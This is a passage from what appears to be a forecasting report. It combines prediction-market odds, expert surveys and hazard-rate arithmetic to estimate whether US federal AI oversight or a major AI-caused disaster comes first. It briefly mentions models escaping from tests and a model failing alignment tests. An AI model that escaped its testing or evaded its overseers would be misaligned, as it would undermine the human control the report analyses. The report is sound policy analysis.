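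| Manifold | February 2026; six traders | AI blamed for at least 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 | 73% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Late 2025; 272 experts | Dangerous AI capabilities lead to over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or "civilization-scale intangible harms" by 2030 | 21.5% |
| Metaculus | October 2024; 384 forecasters | An AI failure is the cause, if a global catastrophe happens by 2100 | 30% |

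The Forecasting Research Institute's question is the most useful because its death threshold is almost the same as the one used here. Its experts and superforecasters gave a 25 percent chance that such an event, if it ever happens, will come by 2031, and a 50 percent chance that it will come by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the experts' probability that the event ever happens gives about 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035, or between 3 and 4 percent a year. The same calculation gives slightly higher figures for the superforecasters.

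Their question requires a hundred times as much financial damage as the forecast here, which makes the event less likely, but it also includes military systems, which the definition here mostly leaves out, so the two differences partly cancel out. The respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They answered before the July intrusion and the December cyber results, and many would probably give higher figures now.

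These experts gave a 0.08 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and a 1 percent chance if it is rapid. Assuming a constant annual rate is therefore a simplification, and the real rate probably rises as models improve.

Manifold's prices imply a much higher rate, about 21 percent a year from 2027 to 2030. Its thresholds are close to the ones used here, but a market with 70 traders and no real money can be badly wrong. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that similar Manifold markets contradicted each other. They gave a 56 percent chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people but a 55 percent chance of one that kills at least 1,000, even though any disaster that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one.

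The MIT survey can't be turned into an annual rate in the same way, because the risks it covers overlap heavily. Its experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent, which very few people believe. The survey also counted intangible harms, such as the collapse of democratic norms, and it reported means, which a few very alarmed experts can pull up.

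Pandemics could kill far more people than any of the more likely incidents, but they probably add little to the annual rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Safeguards on the models and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA would lower it to about 0.4 percent.

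### A rate from ordinary software disasters

Since 2017, at least five digital failures or attacks that didn't involve AI have cost more than $1 billion each, or about one every two years. These were the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks in 2017, the Change Healthcare ransomware attack and the faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024, and the attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025.

If AI were a main cause of one in five such events from now on, the chance of a major incident from this source alone would be about 10 percent a year. The one-in-five figure is a guess. AI agents now write and run much more software than they did in 2024, so they will have more chances to cause a failure like CrowdStrike's. But a criminal gang that uses a model to save time could have carried out the same attack without it, and investigators might then decide that AI was not a main cause. A strict reading of "property damage"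 would also exclude much of the cost of the five events, because it was lost business.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities partly because finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". A company can also have a model attack its network before a criminal does. This argument is good for large technology firms, which can fix their systems quickly, but weaker for everyone else. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, but the attack still disrupted British hospitals that had not installed it.

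Companies have also held models back. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would not generally release new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. These decisions should reduce the risk from customers' use of the models, but they do less to reduce the risk of models escaping from tests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

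Earlier warnings about AI have often not come true. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model much weaker than today's, because it feared malicious use. It released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. More recently, Manifold's traders cut their odds of a major incident by the end of 2026 from 34 percent in April 2025 to 25 percent that October, as the months passed without one. Their odds for 2030 stayed at 71 percent.

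The lack of a major incident so far is modest evidence that the annual risk is low. If the annual chance had been 20 percent since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the probability of four years without a major incident would be 41 percent. At 2 percent a year it would be 92 percent, a little more than twice as high. This evidence is weaker than the ratio suggests, because for most of those four years no model could have broken into a network like Zero Energy.

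### Low, middle and high rates

An annual rate here means the chance of a major incident during a year, given that none has happened before it starts.

The low rate is 2 percent, which is close to what the public's forecast of 35 percent by 2050 implies and fits the quiet record well. It assumes that "main cause" and "property damage" are read strictly and that defenders mostly keep up.

The middle rate is 7 percent, about halfway between the experts' 3 to 4 percent and the 10 percent from ordinary software disasters. The experts' figure is probably too low for this forecast, because their financial threshold was so high and they answered before the second half of 2026. The 10 percent is probably too high, because it counts lost business in full.

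The high rate is 20 percent, close to the rate implied by Manifold's prices. It would be right if AI became a main cause of two in five billion-dollar software disasters, or if AI made such disasters much more common. The December cyber results make that more plausible than it was when Manifold's traders placed their bets.

| Annual rate | Chance by the end of 2028 | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
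| Low, 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Middle, 7% | 14% | 26% |
| High, 20% | 37% | 60% |

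## What odds do forecasters give, and how do the two timings combine?

Several websites collect forecasts about AI laws. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy. People bet play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket and Kalshi. A real-money contract usually pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30 percent.

Each of these forecasting questions covers either laws or disasters, and none covers which comes first. Estimating the order requires converting the separate odds into rates and combining them.

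### Bets on a law in 2026

Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* has the most forecasters. In late July 2026, its 820 forecasters gave a 21 percent chance that this would happen by the end of the year. A Manifold market with the same title resolves the same way, and its 34 traders gave 26 percent in May.

To count, a federal law or order must impose a new safety requirement on private AI companies based on their models' general capabilities. A requirement to report incidents would be enough, as would one to assess risks, even if every company assessed itself. Independent oversight is harder to get, so its chance in 2026 was presumably well below 21 percent. President Trump's June order did not settle the question because the federal review it set up is voluntary.

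The real-money markets don't fit the oversight ladder well. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027* resolves as Yes if Congress bans particular AI systems, limits their training or use, or requires human involvement in their operation. These criteria don't include outside audits, so a federal copy of the Illinois audit law would probably resolve the market as No, while a ban on AI in customer service would resolve it as Yes.

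Kalshi's rules are similar. *Will AI regulation become law in 2026*, a listing of the Kalshi market by the crypto wallet company Solflare, shows that some limits on trade in foreign AI products would also count. Kalshi's official contract terms, *AILEGISLATION*, accept only bills that Congress.gov lists as law, so executive orders don't count.

Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026* (2026) comes closest to level three. It requires a new law or final agency rule on models about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5, and excludes voluntary frameworks, executive orders and June's export controls. Its seven traders gave 35 percent in June, which is hard to reconcile with the 21 percent that hundreds of people gave to a much easier condition. Only the Mythos market counts agency rules, which could raise its odds, but agencies rarely finish a rule in six months.

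In February, the 18 traders in another small market, Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, gave a 66 percent chance that Congress would sort AI applications into risk categories, with different rules for each, by January 3, 2027. This was never plausible, because the House had voted the year before to suspend nearly all state AI laws.

Manifold's market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027* fell from 38 percent in November 2025, when Republican leaders were trying to attach a ban on state AI laws to the defense bill, to 24 percent the following March. A preemption law could include oversight. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* points out that supporters needed the votes of seven Democratic senators and would have to offer them real federal AI policy in exchange. It still concluded that the most likely outcome was that the effort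 would fail.

### Longer deadlines

The Metaculus question closest to the forecast is whether a federal law, regulation or executive order will mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029, the day Trump's term ends. Forecasters gave this a 35 percent chance in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), a separate question on whether the odds would rise. The odds had dropped to 25 percent by October.

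Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) concerns level four. Its 72 forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that, before 2028, the government would be able to veto frontier AI deployment.

Manifold's traders expected far more. In February 2026, the related markets listed on the page for Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025* had a federal license requirement for frontier developers by 2028 at 49 percent and testing requirements at 82 percent. The testing figure was also 82 percent in September 2024, in January 2025 and, according to Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models*, in April 2026. It was the same on all four dates even though Trump replaced Biden, revoked Biden's AI order and backed a ban on state AI laws during those 19 months, so hardly anyone can have been trading on the news.

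The Metaculus user sandman (2025) proposed a different kind of test in *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*. Forecasters give a 60 percent chance that at least one frontier model will be released that year without an outside evaluation. The other 40 percent isn't the chance of a law requiring evaluations, because companies might arrange them all voluntarily.

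| Event | Site and date of odds | Chance | Participants | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New federal safety requirement in 2026 | Metaculus, July 2026 | 21% | 820 | Often below two |
| The same | Manifold, May 2026 | 26% | 34 | Often below two |
| Law with a ban, training or use limits, or human involvement, in 2026 | Polymarket, May 2026 | 30% | $98,190 traded | None |
| Law restricting products that use language models, by January 1, 2027 | Kalshi, via Solflare, March 2026 | 32% | Not listed | None |
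| Binding law or rule on "Mythos-class" models in 2026 | Manifold, June 2026 | 35% | 7 | Mostly three |
| Limits on models above a certain size, by January 3, 2027 | Manifold, February 2026 | 26% | 18 | None |
| Federal preemption of state AI laws, by January 3, 2027 | Manifold, March 2026 | 24% | 13 | None |
| Mandatory safety checks before January 20, 2029 | Metaculus, October 2025 | 25% | Not listed | Two or three, if outsiders do the checking |
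| Government veto over deployment before 2028 | Metaculus, 2025 | 10% | 72 | Four |
| Testing requirements by 2028 | Manifold, April 2026 | 82% | Not listed | Two or three |
| License to develop frontier models by 2028 | Manifold, February 2026 | 49% | Not listed | Four |
| Frontier model released in 2029 with no outside evaluation | sandman, October 2025 | 60% | 49 | One or higher |

All of these odds predate Trump's "hoax" posts, the Joint Commitment and the midterms. The 2026 questions are nearly over, and Congress has passed nothing that would clearly resolve them as Yes. Questions with later deadlines are more useful, though their odds are also older.

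### A question about order

Metaculus once came close to considering AI laws and disasters together. Its staff worked with the Future of Life Institute to write four scenarios for 2030, and asked experts which developments and policies would lead to each. But the scenarios differed in how fast AI advances and how much labs and countries cooperate, so they leave open whether oversight or a major incident comes first.

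A forecasting site could easily ask whether Congress will enact compulsory outside checks on frontier developers before a major AI incident. It is harder to decide how the question should resolve if neither has happened by the deadline. If it resolves as No, its odds measure the chance that oversight comes by the deadline and before any major incident. If the site cancels the question and returns the bets, the odds measure the chance that oversight comes first, given that at least one of the two happens by the deadline, which can be much higher.

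A real-money version might be illegal. On November 19, 2026, the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would bar contracts on terrorism, assassination, war or an individual's death (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill*). A contract that paid out after an AI-assisted terrorist attack would clearly be at risk, though one on a billion dollars of damage from a software failure might still be allowed.

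### How good is the record?

In 2025 Congress rejected the moratorium on state AI laws and passed no law regulating frontier developers. Forecasters had questions open on both.

The moratorium questions had different criteria, which could have led them to resolve differently. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) accepted a moratorium of any length, including one tied to federal funding. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) required at least five years. Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill* (2025) could also count a weaker version, its creator said, if the penalties were so severe that no state would realistically regulate AI. If Marsha Blackburn had kept to her five-year deal with Ted Cruz, traders could have disputed how that question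 should resolve. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025* (2025) covered the original ten-year provision and resolved as No.

Questions about whether an AI law would pass in 2025 also needed careful rules. In May 2025, Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* (2025) notes that the act did not count, because the contract was about regulating language models.

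| Event | Site | Participants | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium becomes law by July 14, 2025 | Manifold | 61 | Resolved No |
| Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | Manifold | 100 | 1% |
| Senate passes any moratorium through reconciliation in 2025 | Good Judgment Open | Not listed | 3% |
| Moratorium of at least five years in the budget law | Metaculus | 19 | 0.1% |
| US regulates AI development by the end of 2025 | Manifold | 35 | 45% in September 2024, 41% in January 2025; resolved No |
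| Law regulating language models in 2025 | Robinhood | Not listed | 1% in December 2025 |

Two more forecasts ended the same way. In early December 2025, the consensus in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a substantive federal AI law a 1 percent chance. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025* lists 499 traders in Polymarket's market on that question, and Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025* shows the market at 0 percent after it closed.

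The very low odds are weak evidence of forecasting skill. Metaculus opened its moratorium question on June 30, the day before the Senate voted the clause down, and forecasting the result after the vote took no skill. The early odds are a better test, and they were poor. Manifold's traders put the chance of federal regulation by the end of 2025 at 41 percent just as a president opposed to regulation took office. Still, events with a 41 percent chance fail to happen 59 percent of the time, so one miss doesn't prove that the odds were wrong.

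These questions also provide fewer separate tests of forecasters than their number suggests, because all the answers depended on two facts, that the moratorium failed and that Congress passed no law. Someone who knew nothing about AI or Congress would have outscored nearly everyone in 2025 by giving every AI bill a 1 percent chance, but would be badly wrong the first time a bill passed.

### What thin trading does to the odds

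A market price is informative if people who think it is wrong can make money by correcting it. In markets on AI legislation, they mostly can't make enough to bother. Over two days in May 2026, Polymarket's price rose from about 28 to 30 percent with $17 traded. On another day it fell 7 points with $151.51 traded, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027*. Polymarket normally displays the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, so the price can move when a single trader withdraws an offer.

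Play-money bets can also rest on weak evidence. One automated account on the Manifold twin market switched from betting No to betting Yes after a language model with web access produced an estimate of 45 percent. That estimate was based partly on a Senate committee's approval of a bill on chatbot disclosures and age checks. The rules exclude requirements aimed at a specific application or audience, so that bill would probably not have counted.

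Metaculus has far more participants, but some of the forecasts behind its July odds had probably not been updated since January. Its 820-person question was part of a contest that ranked people only on their forecasts as of January 17, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*. Later updates could earn points on the site's general leaderboards but did not affect who won the $10,000 in prizes.

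Traders did better on executive action. In early May, Octagon AI's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models* (2026) reported that traders in one market expected Trump to order such a review before 2027, and he signed an order on June 2. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reports that for several days observers had believed David Sacks, Elon Musk and others had stopped it. But a president can revive an order much faster than a bill can get through both chambers. The order also left testing voluntary, so traders who predicted it had not predicted independent oversight.

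### Forecasters underestimated AI. Did they underestimate Congress?

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier questions, were furthest off, along with the public. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies passed that by July. Todd had expected more progress than most people, but he still guessed that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of the year, and they reached 94 percent by September.

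The odds of a law shouldn't rise by the same amount. More computing power and better training methods improve models regardless of what senators think, but a law would still need nine Republican votes and could be vetoed. The little evidence from Manifold suggests that people overestimated how much legislation would pass.

If both errors persist, incidents would come sooner than forecasters think and laws later, so an incident would be more likely to come first than their odds imply. On the other hand, Mythos's hacking abilities helped persuade Lori Trahan to write an audit bill, and surprising progress could sway more members of Congress, though how much is a guess.

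### The formula

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Here *o* is the yearly rate for oversight and *i* is the yearly rate for a major incident. We assume for now that both stay constant and neither affects the other.

The chance that neither has happened by time *t* is e^(−(o+i)t). During the next short interval, oversight arrives with a chance of *o* times the interval's length. Adding up those chances from now until year *T* gives the probability that oversight comes first:

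o/(o+i) × (1 − e^(−(o+i)T))

The part in the large brackets is the chance that at least one of the two happens within *T* years. The fraction in front is the share of those cases in which oversight comes first. Replacing the top of the fraction with *i* gives the chance that the incident comes first. The share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so if the rates are constant, oversight is more likely to come first for any *T* whenever *o* is larger than *i*.

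The values *o* = 0.25, *i* = 0.10 and *T* = 4 illustrate the arithmetic and aren't estimates. The rates add up to 0.35, so the probability that at least one event happens in the period is 1 − e^(−1.4), or about 0.753. Oversight's share of the combined rate is 0.25/0.35, or 71 percent. Oversight comes first with a probability of 54 percent and the incident with 22 percent, leaving 25 percent for neither (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). A prediction market that returned all bets if neither happened should trade at 71 percent, while one that resolved as No in that case should trade at 54 percent.

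Suppose the law must also be in force before the incident, and that it takes effect 18 months after Congress enacts it. Congress must then enact it within 2.5 years for it to apply within four, so *T* falls to 2.5. The 18-month wait must also pass without an incident, which multiplies the result by e^(−1.5i), or about 0.86. The probability that the law comes first drops from 54 to 36 percent. The probability that the incident comes first rises to 28 percent, because it now includes incidents that happen after the law is enacted but before it takes effect.

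### What constant rates leave out

Congress doesn't act at a constant rate. It is unlikely to pass anything in the first months of 2027, and the chance that a bill is signed could jump in January 2029, when a new president takes office. Near misses might also raise *o*, as the incidents of 2026 may have done. Faster AI progress might raise both rates, because stronger models can do more damage and worry more senators.

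The table changes the illustration in one way at a time.

| Change to the illustration | Oversight first | Incident first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 54% | 22% | 25% |
| Law must be in force, after 18 months | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| *o* is 0.10 for two years, then 0.40 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| A near miss after one year doubles *o* for two years | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Fast progress doubles both rates | 67% | 27% | 6% |
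| Fast progress doubles only *i* | 46% | 37% | 17% |

Waiting for the election lowers the chance that oversight comes first by only four points, because the total chance of a law over the four years stays the same and an incident just has more time to happen before it. The near-miss row assumes that a near miss has a strong effect lasting two years, the period in which Thomas Birkland usually looks for such effects. The historical record gives little reason to expect that.

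If fast AI progress raises the rates of oversight and incidents by the same factor, the ratio between them stays the same. This is the optimistic case, because better models can make an incident more likely as soon as a company trains them, while an oversight bill still has to go through committee.

Oversight may also lower *i*, as it is meant to, but a drop that comes after oversight doesn't affect this forecast, because the order is already settled. The formula slightly understates oversight's chances if companies become more careful before Congress acts, perhaps because they expect a law or already have auditors under the Joint Commitment. In the version where the law must be in force, it also slightly understates them if developers prepare during the 18-month wait.

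### Rates for each level

A forecast that gives an event probability *p* within *T* years implies a constant rate of −ln(1 − p)/T a year. Metaculus' odds on mandatory safety checks before January 2029 imply a rate of about 0.13 for the August 2025 figure and 0.09 for October. The 10 percent for a government veto implies about 0.05. Manifold's 82 percent for testing requirements implies at least 0.6, which would mean a 45 percent or higher chance of a federal law each year. That price is so stale that it deserves almost no weight.

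The 43 percent success rate that Gilens and Page found for very popular proposals implies a similar figure to Metaculus', 0.14 a year.

The prospects for a federal law have improved since Metaculus collected those odds. Members of both parties have written bills with compulsory checks, Democrats have won the House, and Anthropic's chief executive wants a federal power to block training. Before the midterms, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. But the Metaculus question counts executive orders, which the forecast leaves out, and Trump can veto anything Congress passes. An annual rate of 0.15 for level two or higher seems reasonable. It implies a 26 percent chance of a federal law by the end of 2028 if no incident happens first, and 45 percent by the end of 2030.

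The stricter levels need lower rates. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones passed, and a compromise in Congress would probably drop the power to block models before it dropped audits. Developers have also accepted audits more readily. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI openly endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed the legislature. The table uses 0.08 for levels three and four together and 0.06 for level four alone. These rates are close because most current bills that would require government testing would also let officials stop a model.

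The low, middle and high yearly chances of an incident are 2, 7 and 20 percent, which correspond to hazard rates of about 0.02, 0.07 and 0.22. The three middle columns use the middle rate, and every figure covers the four years to the end of 2030.

| What counts as oversight | *o* | Oversight first | Incident first | Neither | Oversight first at the low and high incident rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
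| Level one, voluntary | Already exists | | | | |
| Level two in any state | Illinois, July 2026 | | | | |
| Level two or higher, federal law enacted | 0.15 | 40% | 19% | 41% | 44% and 31% |
| The same, in force after 18 months | 0.15 | 26% | 23% | 51% | 30% and 17% |
| Level three or four, federal law enacted | 0.08 | 24% | 22% | 54% | 26% and 19% |
| Level four, federal law enacted | 0.06 | 19% | 23% | 59% | 21% and 14% |

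In the first two rows oversight has already come first, though the second row depends on how investigators judge the Minab school strike.

At the middle incident rate, a federal audit law is about twice as likely as a major incident to come first, while a federal power to block models is slightly less likely than an incident to come first. At the high incident rate, the incident is more likely to come first at every level of federal oversight, even audits, where the odds are 46 percent for the incident and 31 percent for the law. The choice of incident rate therefore matters at least as much as any argument about Congress, and it is based on much weaker data.

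The waiting period matters almost as much. The 26 percent chance of a law in force assumes the 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act. With the six-month wait in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the chance would be 35 percent.

Shorter deadlines make "neither" more likely. By the end of 2028, the same rates give a federal audit law a 24 percent chance of coming first, an incident 12 percent, and neither 64 percent. Assuming a constant rate also causes the largest errors at short deadlines. If *o* is really 0.10 while Trump is president and 0.20 afterward, oversight's chance of coming first by the end of 2028 falls from 24 to 17 percent, while its chance by the end of 2030 falls only from 40 to 39 percent.
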